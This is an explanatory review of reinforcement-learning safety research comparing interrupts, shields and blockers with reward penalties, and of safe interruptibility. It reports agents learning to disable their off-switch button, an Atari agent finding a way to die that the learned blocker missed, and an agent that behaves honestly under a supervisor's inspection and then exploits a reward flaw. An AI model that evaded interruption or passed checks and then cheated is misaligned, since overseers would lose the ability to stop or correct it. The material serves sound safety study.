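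They found a similar limit for instructions about what an agent could do. "Always be able to return to the start" tells the agent to avoid places it can't return from, but doesn't require it to go back. Similarly, a robot can be told to stay where its supervisor could stop it, whether or not the supervisor ever does. If the designers know a building completely, they can list the forbidden places and penalise the robot for entering them. But no ordinary reward expresses the instruction in every building, because such a reward can't depend on which places turn out to be dead ends.

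Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markov rewards can fail to express even one simple goal, such as always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. In the warehouse, the manager might want the robot to pass people on the same side in every aisle, but not care whether that side is left or right. If both habits earn the highest possible return, then left and right must both be best choices in each aisle. A robot that mixes them therefore earns the same return, so no Markov reward can make only the two consistent habits best.

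Abel and colleagues also devised an efficient method for finding a suitable reward or determining that none exists. They tried it on random tasks in very small environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tested, rewards could express only some of the tasks. They also proved that even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. Designers who don't know where the robot will operate may therefore be unable to choose a suitable reward.

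Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when preferences do reduce to a Markov reward. They considered preferences between possible histories of what an agent sees and does, including gambles between such histories, and allowed the discount rate to vary with the event. A suitable reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
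|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, the designer prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | Anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C leaves the preference between them unchanged |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same event before A and B multiplies the strength of the preference by γ, the discount rate for that event |

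Lexicographic priority breaks the continuity condition. Suppose a designer must choose between a certain late delivery and a gamble that ends in either a punctual delivery or an injury. Continuity requires some probability of injury at which the designer is indifferent between the two. A designer who refuses the gamble whenever that probability is above zero is never indifferent. Shakerinava and colleagues show that a reward made of two numbers can represent this preference. The first number records the probability of staying safe. The second records how well the task goes and matters only when the options are equally safe.

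The passing rule breaks the fifth condition because the better side in one aisle depends on what the robot did in another. Bowling and colleagues note that adding information to the agent's state can solve this problem. If the state includes the side the robot chose first, the designers can penalise the robot for switching.

The other conditions can also be disputed. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that encoding every goal as a reward assumes that all goals can be compared and measured on a common scale. Beaudoin and Sloman doubted this assumption when they described the committee member who won't trade away a rule against discrimination.

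### Same behaviour, different agents

A penalty and an interrupt can still produce the same behaviour in a familiar building. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to sentences, since two differently worded sentences can have the same meaning. They distinguish what a reward can express from how easily an agent can compute with it. A robot may therefore stop for the same people under either design while performing quite different computations.

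Abel and Ho give an example of how averaging plans can differ from combining goals. In one situation, a rat wants a big piece of cheese and a small blue piece on one side of its path. In another, it wants the big piece and a small pink piece on the other side. If the rat averages its best paths for the two situations, it may go straight to the big piece and miss both small ones. It collects all three if it combines the goals before planning.

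A penalty combines the goals before the robot plans. An interrupt leaves the delivery plan as it is and overrides it with another behaviour when somebody appears. So an interrupt can't fully replace a penalty either, unless the planner also accounts for likely interruptions.

Later training can also add rewards for fast deliveries that outweigh a collision penalty, as the rush order did, but a hard-wired brake keeps the same threshold until somebody changes it. This protects people if the new rewards are a mistake, but it also keeps a badly chosen threshold in place.

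Interrupts and reward penalties also differ when the robot's estimates are wrong. A robot that underestimates the danger may choose a risky aisle, and an interrupt that relies on the same value estimates will fail to stop it. An interrupt triggered by a separate detector may still work. If the planner and the detector each miss one person in a hundred, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only one person in 10,000. In a dark aisle, however, both may well miss the same person, so joint failures would be more common.

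## What happened when both were tried on the same task?

The best way to separate the effects of an interrupt and a reward penalty would be to train four versions of an agent on the same task: one with only the interrupt, one with only the penalty, one with both and one with neither. Researchers have seldom done this, because most were trying to build an agent that worked and used whatever helped. But in several experiments, they removed or changed at least one mechanism in an agent that had both.

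### A robot that reconsiders at the right moment

Psychologists have described emotions both as interrupts and as the effects of reward and punishment, and robot designers can copy either idea. In *The Role of Emotions*, Gadanho and Hallam (1997) used a simulated robot's emotions as its reward and found this "not very helpful". A reward based on raw sensations worked much better. In *Emotion-triggered Learning in Autonomous Robot Control*, Gadanho and Hallam (1999) then used the emotions to determine when to interrupt what the robot was doing, and the robot learned more efficiently than with more traditional methods.

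The controller that came out of this work used emotions for both jobs. *Learning Behavior-Selection by Emotions and Cognition in a Multi-Goal Robot Task* (Gadanho, 2003) tested it against later versions on a survival task. The robot moves through a maze with lights in two opposite corners, each marking an energy source. To recharge, it has to bump into a source, which releases energy briefly, and then quickly turn around, because it takes in energy through its rear light sensors. A source runs out after a few charges and recovers slowly, so the robot has to travel between the two. It should avoid collisions everywhere else.

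The robot chooses between three built-in behaviours: avoiding obstacles, seeking light and following walls. It learns which behaviour suits which situation through Q-learning. It also has to decide when to stop one behaviour and choose again, which is harder because a behaviour may take any amount of time and often fails.

Gadanho replaced the emotions with a simpler goal system that tracks the robot's energy, its freedom from collisions and whether it is moving. The reward is high when all three are satisfactory or improving. The system also detects marked changes in any of the three, such as energy falling to a dangerous level, and signs that a change is coming, such as a light getting brighter. Each of these events raises or lowers the reward and interrupts the current behaviour so that the robot chooses again.

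The same events affected the reward and triggered interrupts, so Gadanho could remove either effect and keep the other. Each version ran 100 times for three million steps, and the table gives averages for the last 500,000 steps. Energy ranges from 0 to 1.

| Version of the robot | Energy | Steps with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Original controller with emotions | 0.54 | 2.14% |
| Goal system, complete | 0.61 | 1.21% |
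| Changes don't affect the reward | 0.57 | 1.07% |
| Predictions don't affect the reward | 0.62 | 1.09% |
| Changes don't interrupt | 0.52 | 2.67% |
| Predictions don't interrupt | 0.00 | 0% in most runs |
| Random behaviour at regular intervals | 0.02 | 3.74% |

Removing the events from the reward slowed learning but made little difference in the end. Performance suffered much more when the events were removed from the interrupts instead. The robot collided more than twice as often when changes no longer interrupted it. When predictions no longer interrupted it, it ran out of energy, and it usually avoided collisions only because it had stopped moving, after which nothing happened that could have interrupted it.

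The interrupts let the robot choose at useful moments, but it still needed the rest of its reward to learn what to choose. When Gadanho removed energy from the reward entirely, the robot's average energy fell to 0.03. When she removed collisions from the reward, collisions rose to 2.89% of steps.

Gadanho then added a memory for simple rules, which raised average energy to 0.69 and reduced collisions to 0.74% of steps. A version of this robot that switched behaviours at fixed intervals, instead of in response to events, had an average energy of 0.09 and collided on 4.36% of steps. It did worse than a version that kept the interrupts but learned nothing, which had an average energy of 0.25 and collided on 1.20% of steps.

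These comparisons are flawed, however, because the robot updates its values only when it chooses a behaviour, so removing an interrupt also removes an occasion for learning. Switching at fixed intervals does the opposite, filling the robot's training with steps on which nothing happened. The fairest comparison is probably between the two robots that learned nothing. The one that switched when something happened had an energy of 0.25, and the one that switched at regular intervals had 0.02. Even these two may have differed in other ways, since an untrained network's choices aren't necessarily random.

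Gadanho's interrupts are also milder than a brake, because they only make the robot choose again using its learned values.

### Changing priorities without interrupting

In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem, but their agent adjusts its priorities at every step. It plays a game on a three-by-three grid with a fruit tree and a box of batteries. The agent starts with six units of energy, every action uses one, and a battery refills its energy. It can also ask for help, which ends the game.

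Liu and colleagues first trained a controller to act well under any weighting of two goals, collecting fruit and keeping its energy up. They then froze the controller and trained a second network to choose the weighting at each step. This network received one point for every step the agent survived and nothing for fruit or batteries. The researchers call this network's choices "emotional preferences", but don't claim that the agent feels anything.

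| How the agent set its priorities | Steps survived | Fruit collected |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weighting | 12.88 | 1.75 |
| Rule based on energy left | 11.81 | 1.47 |
| Rule based on batteries left | 14.53 | 1.24 |
| Learned weighting | 14.97 | 1.37 |
| No weighting, trained only to survive | 16.00 | 0.09 |

The rule based on energy, the closest thing here to an alarm, puts 90% of the weight on energy when energy falls to three units or fewer, and 10% otherwise. It did worse than the best fixed weighting. The rule based on the battery box did nearly as well as the learned weighting, which suggests that what a detector monitors matters more than having one. The learned weighting followed a similar pattern to the battery-box rule. In 93.3% of the situations where it put all the weight on fruit, no batteries were left.

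None of these agents has an interrupt. The controller chooses a new action at every step anyway, and the game waits while it does so, so the agent has no long activity to break off and no deadline to miss. The experiment shows that a learned adjustment of priorities can beat a fixed one, but not whether an interrupt would have done better.

It also includes an example of a penalty with an unwanted effect. Agents with all the weight on energy survived only 11.98 steps, because they tended to collect the batteries and then ask for help. Every action took away a point of energy reward, so once they had the batteries, ending the game was presumably the best way to avoid losing more.

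### Blocking catastrophes in video games

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, made a more direct comparison between blocking an agent and penalising it. They defined one catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defences in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

A person watched every frame for the first four and a half hours of training. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person replaced its action with a safe one and penalized the agent. Saunders and colleagues then trained a neural network, the *blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions and take over for the rest of training. The agents in the comparison group received the same kind of penalty, but nothing blocked them after the person left. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was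 larger than anything the agent could earn in a game, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile.

Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The blocked agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The penalised agents caused far fewer catastrophes than the agents with no oversight, but they never completely stopped causing them, and they scored lower than the blocked agents.

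In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting, the same problem that led other researchers to add a fear model. They counted how often the blocked agent still attempted a catastrophe after it had mastered the game:

| | Attempts per 1,000 games |
|---|---|
| Normal agent | 12 |
| Always takes its top-rated action, still learning | 79 |
| Some random choice, learning switched off | 3 |
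| Always takes its top-rated action, learning switched off | 0 |

While the agent was still learning, its attempts at catastrophic actions kept returning even with the random choices switched off, so the learning itself must have been bringing them back. The agent's probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. A penalty that was large enough in theory failed because the network didn't retain its effect. The blocker worked regardless of what the network retained. It also stopped every catastrophe when Saunders and colleagues attached it to other agents, including one they had trained to seek out catastrophes.

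This is a controlled test of what blocking adds to a penalty. It does not show whether the penalty added anything, because every blocked agent was also penalised. The Space Invaders comparison is even weaker because the learning method reduced every reward to plus or minus one, so the penalty could not outweigh the points an agent might gain.

### How an agent got past the blocker

Road Runner was harder because an agent can gain by dying at the right moment. It then repeats part of the first level, where it scores more easily than on the second. Saunders and colleagues' first blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for a long time. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way: it ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the coyote to catch it. The blocker didn't prevent this, probably because its training data contained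 few similar examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

The agent could get past the blocker without knowing it existed, because it tried many things and earned points for the ones the blocker missed. The penalty didn't help because the blocker triggered it too, so any death the blocker failed to recognise also went unpunished. Using a separate detector to trigger the penalty might have caught some of these deaths.

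Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's training examples and retrained it. The death rate fell from one in 500 frames to one in 10,000. With no oversight, the rate was one in 200.

All the catastrophes in these experiments were ones that an agent could avoid at the last moment, so the person needed no skill at the game. Even so, the method takes a lot of human time:

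time = seconds per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. The new agent attempted a catastrophe every 166 frames. An agent that had already learned to avoid them might attempt one every 100,000 frames, and the same training would then take about 110 days. Examples for an alarm are therefore fastest to collect while the agent still attempts catastrophes often.

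### Blocking with a guarantee

A blocker that learns from examples can miss whatever the examples leave out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) instead compute the blocking rule, which they call a *shield*, from a written specification of what must never happen and a simplified model of the agent's surroundings.

One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in one or two litres a second, and up to one litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve has to stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. If the agent opens the valve when the tank holds 94 litres, six litres could flow in over three seconds while none flow out, and the tank would reach 100 litres before the agent may close the valve. The shield therefore stops the agent from opening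 the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, well before there is any overflow to detect.

The algorithm finds such rules by treating the problem as a game between the agent and its surroundings, which may do anything the model allows. It works out the states from which the agent can avoid breaking the specification forever, whatever the surroundings do. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to another such state. For the tank, this game had about 600 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

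A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that in either case the agent never breaks the specification, even while learning. They also proved that the shield forbids an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

The proof assumes that the model includes everything the real surroundings might do. If the water sometimes came in at three litres a second, the tank could overflow even with the shield working as designed. The algorithm counts any event outside the model as a win for the agent, because it cannot plan for such events. In the warehouse, a shield based on the assumption that people never move faster than two metres a second would guarantee nothing about the child on the scooter. The guarantee also requires that the specification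 forbid the right things and that the shield receive correct information about the state.

Alshiekh and colleagues came closer than the others to testing the shield and the penalty separately. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls, staying on a bomb or running into another agent. In the first world, they compared an unshielded robot, an unshielded robot with large penalties and a shielded robot with penalties for actions the shield corrected. The unshielded robot with large penalties was the only one that never reached the highest reward. In the second world, they ran shielded robots with and without penalties. The only one to find the best route had no penalty and gave the shield three ranked actions to choose from instead of one.

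So adding a penalty to a working shield can make the agent perform worse. The penalty discourages actions that the shield would have corrected anyway, and may steer the agent away from useful ones nearby. But the evidence comes from one small world and consists of learning curves with no statistical test, and no robot was trained without any penalty for actual violations. The shielded robots also learned from up to four actions per step, so the extra updates may explain their faster learning as much as the shield does.

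In a driving task, a shielded car without penalties never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations without changing the score.

Without a penalty, an agent may keep choosing unsafe actions indefinitely, because the shield replaces each one and the agent receives the reward for the replacement. Even with a penalty, the agent's final policy may include some unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training either way. A penalty might still make the agent act more safely if someone removes the shield.

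### Endings that stop nothing

Some methods look like interrupts but act only through the reward. In *CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot to walk in simulation with more than 60 limits, including limits on the force in its joints. When the robot exceeds a limit, it keeps walking, but the algorithm assigns a probability δ that all its reward ends at that moment. The algorithm then multiplies the reward from that moment on by 1 − δ, and the robot learns from the smaller amount.

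For a single limit,

δ = p × (size of the violation / largest recent violation)

where p is the highest probability allowed for that limit. If the robot breaks several limits at once, the algorithm uses the largest δ. Suppose the robot expects 100 more points, p is 0.25 and the violation is half as large as the largest recent one. Then δ is 0.125, and the violation costs the robot 12.5 points on average.

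This is a reward penalty whose size depends on what the agent stands to gain. If all the rewards tripled, the agent would lose 37.5 points for the violation, whereas a fixed penalty would stay the same. But the method requires rewards that are never negative. A robot that expected to lose points would be better off if its reward ended, so it would have a reason to break the limits.

Chane-Sane and colleagues compared several versions on flat ground in simulation, measuring how often any joint exceeded its force limit:

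| Method | Reward | Time over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward always ends at any violation | 0 | – |
| Highest probability (p = 1) for every limit | 0 | – |
| An established penalty method | 593.2 | 8% |
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |

The two strictest versions learned nothing. A robot that has not yet learned to walk is probably always breaking some limit, so its reward ended before it could learn what worked. CaT avoided this by giving most limits a low probability of ending the reward and raising it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. It kept the probability at 1 only for collisions of the knees or body and for hard footfalls.

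A real robot trained with CaT crossed stairs, a slope and a platform as high as its body in 79.4% of attempts, and exceeded the force limit 0.5% of the time. It often would not take the stairs sideways, and succeeded in only 42.5% of those attempts. A version that treated walking at the requested speed as another limit, instead of rewarding it, succeeded in 85% of attempts to take the stairs sideways and 90.6% of attempts overall, but exceeded the force limit 1.7% of the time.

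These results are good, but the experiment compares one learning signal with another. The method does not stop the real robot when it exceeds a limit, so the experiment provides no evidence about interrupts, despite the word "terminations".

### When every interruption is also a penalty

In other systems, a person actually takes control, and the robot also learns from the intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, which gives the robot a negative reward when a person steps in. The person only has to recognise when things are going wrong, not demonstrate the best action. But the interrupt and the penalty always occur together, so if the robot becomes safer, we can't tell from the results which was responsible. A fair test would need some trials that use each one without the other.

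Most such systems need a person to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives all three jobs to a second agent, which also decides when to hand back control. Both the second agent and the robot learn during the task, and a person can still take over from both. This would reduce the human time that limited Saunders and colleagues' method, but a supervisor that is still learning can presumably make the same kind of mistake as their blocker.

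Researchers are also trying to make shields less rigid. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about repairing a shield's specification so that the agent can still reach its goals. An adaptable shield may cope better with surroundings its designers didn't foresee, but its guarantee also depends on the repairs being correct.

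## Does an agent that is interrupted learn to avoid it?

A learning agent may come to avoid interruptions if they reduce its reward. In an example from Orseau and Armstrong, people carry a robot indoors whenever it rains. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Rain interrupts half of its trips outside, so a trip earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside. A more capable robot might learn to disable the button that stops it.

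The designers could train the robot without interruptions, stop its learning and then add the button. But Orseau and Armstrong wanted a button that people could use while the agent is still learning.

The designers could also delete every interrupted step from the robot's training data, but this can teach the robot something false. If people stop the robot each time it skids on a wet floor and the designers delete those steps, the robot will learn that wet floors never make it skid.

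### Making the interruption part of the agent

Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, so its training data look as if it had chosen the forced actions itself.

Their *interruption scheme* has three parts. The first, I(h), is the probability that an interruption should begin after the history h, which is everything the agent has observed and done so far. The second, θ, is the probability that the agent responds when it should. The third is the response routine, π_INT. If π is the agent's ordinary policy, the probability that it takes action a is

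θI(h) × π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θI(h)) × π(a|h)

Suppose θ is 0.9 and a robot reaches the edge of a cliff, which makes I(h) equal to 1. The response routine always steps back, while the ordinary policy steps back only 20% of the time. The robot then steps back with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. The designers can set θ because it describes how reliably the agent responds, not how often people press the button.

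The definition of safe interruptibility asks how well the agent would do if the interruptions stopped. Take the situation that an interrupted agent has reached at time t, and suppose that nobody ever interrupts it again. Let π* be the best policy from there. The agent's shortfall is

value of π* − value of π

An agent is *safely interruptible* if, for any I and any response routine, the designers can choose values of θ that rise towards 1 over time while the shortfall shrinks to zero. Some agents never stop exploring, so a weaker version requires only that the average shortfall shrink to zero.

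A safely interruptible agent therefore ends up acting as if nobody would interrupt it again, however often people have done so. The rain robot would keep going out for boxes and let people carry it back in. The robot gets less reward this way than by staying inside, but its owners want it to behave this way.

### An example with two states

Orseau and Armstrong show with a small example that maximising reward can conflict with safe interruptibility. In state 1, action b earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is, while action a earns 1 and takes it to state 2. In state 2, action a also earns 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take action b, which earns nothing. The discount rate is 0.5.

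Without interruptions, an agent that always takes action a has a return of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If an interruption occurs half the time in state 2, the return is at most

1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75

This calculation counts only the first possible interruption, so later ones would lower the return further. An agent that stays in state 1 and always takes action b earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and nobody ever interrupts it.

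| Action in state 1 | Value without interruptions | Value when at least half of visits to state 2 bring an interruption |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | At most 1.75 |
| b | 1.8 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the reward it actually receives will choose b. If the interruptions then stopped, it would keep earning 1.8 when it could earn 2. This shortfall of 0.2 never shrinks, so the agent isn't safely interruptible.

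### Why Q-learning and Sarsa differ

Whether a learner ends up choosing a or b depends on which next action's value it uses in its update. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, even if the agent takes a different one, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes.

Suppose a learner already has the correct values for state 2 in a world without interruptions, which are 2 for action a and 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 for action b. Q-learning arrives at a value of 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for action a in state 1, however often people interrupt the agent. The forced moves only teach the agent, correctly, that b is a poor choice in state 2.

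If interruptions force action b half the time, the next action in Sarsa's update is worth 1.5 on average. Sarsa's estimate for action a in state 1 is therefore 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, and it falls further as the interruptions also lower the estimates for state 2. Action b in state 1 is worth 1.8, so Sarsa settles on b.

Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by changing that one term. Their *Safe-Sarsa* draws the next action in the update from the agent's ordinary policy, even if an interruption forced the agent to act differently. They prove that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not, even in the weaker sense. The proofs assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state.

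Orseau and Armstrong also proved the weaker version for an ideal agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but they offer it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down.

### What the guarantee leaves out

If people interrupt an agent every time it enters a state, it can never try other actions there, which is why the definition lets θ start below 1. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong propose, an agent that has visited a state n times ignores an interruption there with probability c/√n, where c is a constant of at most 1. If c is 1, the agent ignores one press in ten after 100 visits and one in a hundred after 10,000. A smaller c makes the button more reliable but slows exploration. At a real cliff, designers should probably make the button work every time,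 even though the robot will then never learn what happens past the edge.

The guarantee also applies only in the long run. It sets no limit on how long the bias can last, so a robot could avoid interruptions for its first year and still meet the definition.

Indifference to interruptions can also be undesirable. If people switch a robot off at 2:00 every morning, it should finish its deliveries beforehand, but a robot that doesn't plan for interruptions may well pick up a box at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong thought that planned interruptions might need a completely different solution.

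An agent that is indifferent to its button also has no reason to preserve it. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky points out that a sufficiently advanced agent that knew about the code for safe interruptibility would have no reason to want that code kept. He also argues that the method only changes what an agent learns after an actual interruption, so it doesn't stop an agent that foresees being switched off from acting first. The ideal agent does plan ahead, but it plans as if its choices will always be carried out, which an agent that understood how its button worked would know to be false.

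### A robot that can disable its button

Leike and colleagues tested safe interruptibility with a robot in a small simulated warehouse. The robot earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per move. Its direct route runs through a narrow corridor where people often need to stop it to prevent collisions with other workers. When it enters a certain square, there is a 50% chance that an interruption holds it there until the episode ends after 100 moves, which leaves it with −100 points. It can prevent this by first detouring to step on a button that disables the interruption.

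The detour reduces the reward by only about four points, so a robot that maximises reward will take it. Leike and colleagues trained two agents. A2C, an on-policy algorithm, learned to disable the interruption. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the button and took the direct route.

Rainbow's result depended on which action its training data recorded. While the interruption held the robot in place, Rainbow kept proposing to move left, but the mechanism replaced this with a move up, into a wall. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that Rainbow learned from the move up. If it had learned from the move it proposed, the data would have shown that moving left from that square achieves nothing. The interruption would then have looked like part of the warehouse, giving Rainbow a reason to avoid it.

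In another test, an agent on its way to a gold coin worth 50 points could first drink whisky, which gave it five points but made it move at random 90% of the time. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated its future reward as if it could still follow the best route afterward. When the researchers replaced Rainbow's update with Sarsa's, it learned to walk around the whisky. Ignoring forced actions therefore stops an agent from learning to disable its button, but also from accounting for damage to itself.

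### Which agents take interruptions into account?

An on-policy learner can ignore interruptions, although these results suggest that only off-policy learners do. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) covers any situation in which the action an agent carries out can differ from the one its policy selects, whether because of a supervisor, a damaged motor or intoxication. It compares Q-learning with two versions of Sarsa. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the next action that the agent carries out, as ordinary Sarsa does, while *Virtual Sarsa* uses one that the policy selects, as Safe-Sarsa does. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, but it ignores interruptions as Q-learning does.

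They also tested an *evolution strategy*, which tries many variations of a policy and favours those with the highest total reward. Anything that affects the total, including interruptions, can therefore influence which variations are favoured.

One experiment used a task with a flaw in its reward to test how far an agent would go to get around a supervisor. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality. Doing the task as intended earns 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 point more in either place. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort the real task, and the agent loses 3 points.

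| Learning method | Disables its off switch | Drinks the whisky | What it does under the supervisor | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Chooses reality, tries to exploit the flaw and gets caught | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | The same | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulation and exploits the flaw there | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No | Works honestly in the simulation, then exploits the flaw in reality | 3 |

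The points in the last column leave out the one time in ten when the task overrode the agent's first choice. All 100 training runs of each method ended with the same behaviour under the supervisor. The off-switch results were less steady, and some runs of virtual Sarsa alternated between using the switch and leaving it alone.

The evolution strategy earned the most reward by passing the inspection and cheating afterwards, although no one had trained it to deceive. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low scores, because the supervisor can see them exploit the flaw.

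No method in the table produces an agent that both leaves its off switch alone and avoids the whisky. Designers can get both results from Q-learning if they record the two kinds of event differently. For an interruption, they record the action the agent carried out. For the whisky, they record the action the agent selected, so that it learns that its choices no longer have their usual effects.

### When other agents learn from the interruption

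An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions of another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose some for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. When it snows and Adam needs to brake, he is afraid to, even though his brake still works.

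Orseau and Armstrong's definition doesn't suit this case, because the best policy for one car depends on what the other does, and learners that adapt to one another may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead require that the likelihood of interruption not change any update, given the same situation and actions. The agents must also keep exploring.

Q-learning agents meet this requirement if they observe everyone's actions, but may not if they observe only their own. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a point only if they match. If interruptions keep forcing the second agent to choose 1, the first will learn that 0 earns nothing, even though they would earn a point if both chose 0.

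El Mhamdi and colleagues propose signaling to every agent when an interruption has affected any of them, and having them all discard that step. This works because, in their model, whether an interruption occurs doesn't depend on how the action turns out. The warning about deleting skids applies to a different case, in which people interrupt the robot because of the outcome, so the deleted steps differ from the rest.

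Even then, interruptions can affect what the agents learn by steering them towards some situations more than others. El Mhamdi and colleagues didn't extend their proofs to neural networks, which they thought might learn too much from the states that interruptions lead to.

### Carrying on in a simulation

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes hiding the interruption from the agent. When somebody presses the button, the robot's software disconnects the agent from its cameras and motors and connects it to a simulation of the same task. The agent keeps working and earning reward in the simulation while a person steers the real robot to safety.

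Returning control of the robot to the agent is harder. If the person has moved the robot, the agent loses reward while getting back to its work, which could teach it to avoid the button. Riedl and Harrison therefore keep the original agent in the simulation while a copy that can't learn drives the robot back. The original takes over once the robot reaches a place where the agent can earn the highest reward it has ever received.

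An experiment on a small grid tested whether an agent learns to avoid being interrupted. The agent earned ten points for each step at its workplace and lost one for each step elsewhere. A simulated person walked around and sometimes pressed a button that sent the agent away. The agent could go to the button and disable it.

| Interruptions | Points in 1,000 steps | Disables the button |
|---|---|---|
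| None | 9,967 | No |
| Only after training | 5,655 | No |
| During training | 9,945 | Yes |
| During training, with the simulation and gradual return | 9,967 | No |
| During training, with the simulation and immediate return | 9,758 | No |

The second row shows why Orseau and Armstrong's problem concerns agents that are still learning. That agent lost over 4,000 points to interruptions but never touched the button, because it had learned its policy without experiencing any interruptions. The fourth row's total includes points the agent earned in the simulation, so it is less impressive than it looks. The real robot spent 263 of the 1,000 steps away from its work.

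The gradual return was probably necessary. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button and removed the penalty for being away from work, the agent with the immediate return always disabled the button, while the one with the gradual return still did not disable it.

The simulation also has to match reality closely. If the task is harder in the simulation, the agent may learn to avoid the button, and if it is easier, the agent may learn to press it. Riedl and Harrison do not prove that their method always works, and they say it gives no guarantee if the agent can inspect and change its own code. The method also depends on deceiving the agent, which becomes harder as agents become more capable.

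### Agents trained by policy gradients

Most of these results concern agents that learn a value for each action and pick the action with the highest value. Language-model agents commonly learn by *policy gradients*. After an attempt at a task, this training makes each action more likely if the rewards that followed were better than expected, and less likely if they were worse. A2C, which learned to disable its interruption, also uses policy gradients. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

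Training only on the actions that the agent chose itself can still teach it to avoid interruption, because an interruption also affects the return credited to earlier actions. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows mathematically that a step on which something else fully controls the agent contributes nothing to the policy gradient. In the two-state example, the forced action in state 2 would therefore have no direct effect on the policy. But action a in state 1 would still lead to a return of at most 1.75, compared with 1.8 for action b, so training would still favour b. To prevent this, the designers would also have to correct the return that they credit to the earlier actions.

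Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, used Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme to train simulated drones by policy gradients, and left the overridden steps out of the policy update. But a second network, which estimates values, still learned from returns that included the interruptions. Training could therefore still count an interruption against the actions that came before it. The experiment doesn't show whether this would make a drone avoid interruptions, because they came at random times in training and the drone couldn't prevent them.

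Conrad and colleagues studied what happens when the drone gets control back. Its policy relies on a memory of recent traffic, which becomes less useful while somebody else is flying. They ran pairs of flights with the same starting conditions and interrupted one flight in each pair. There were more collisions after interruptions, so an agent may accept an interruption and still be dangerous afterwards. Their best design, which includes a signal that an override has occurred, had 74% fewer of these collisions than a standard policy.

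How the training software records a stop can matter as much as the learning method. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lunar lander that already had a partly successful policy. A supervisor could stop the lander, and the penalty for being stopped was zero, so the policy should not have changed. But the software recorded each stop as the end of the task, after which no more reward was possible. The lander learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate collapsed.

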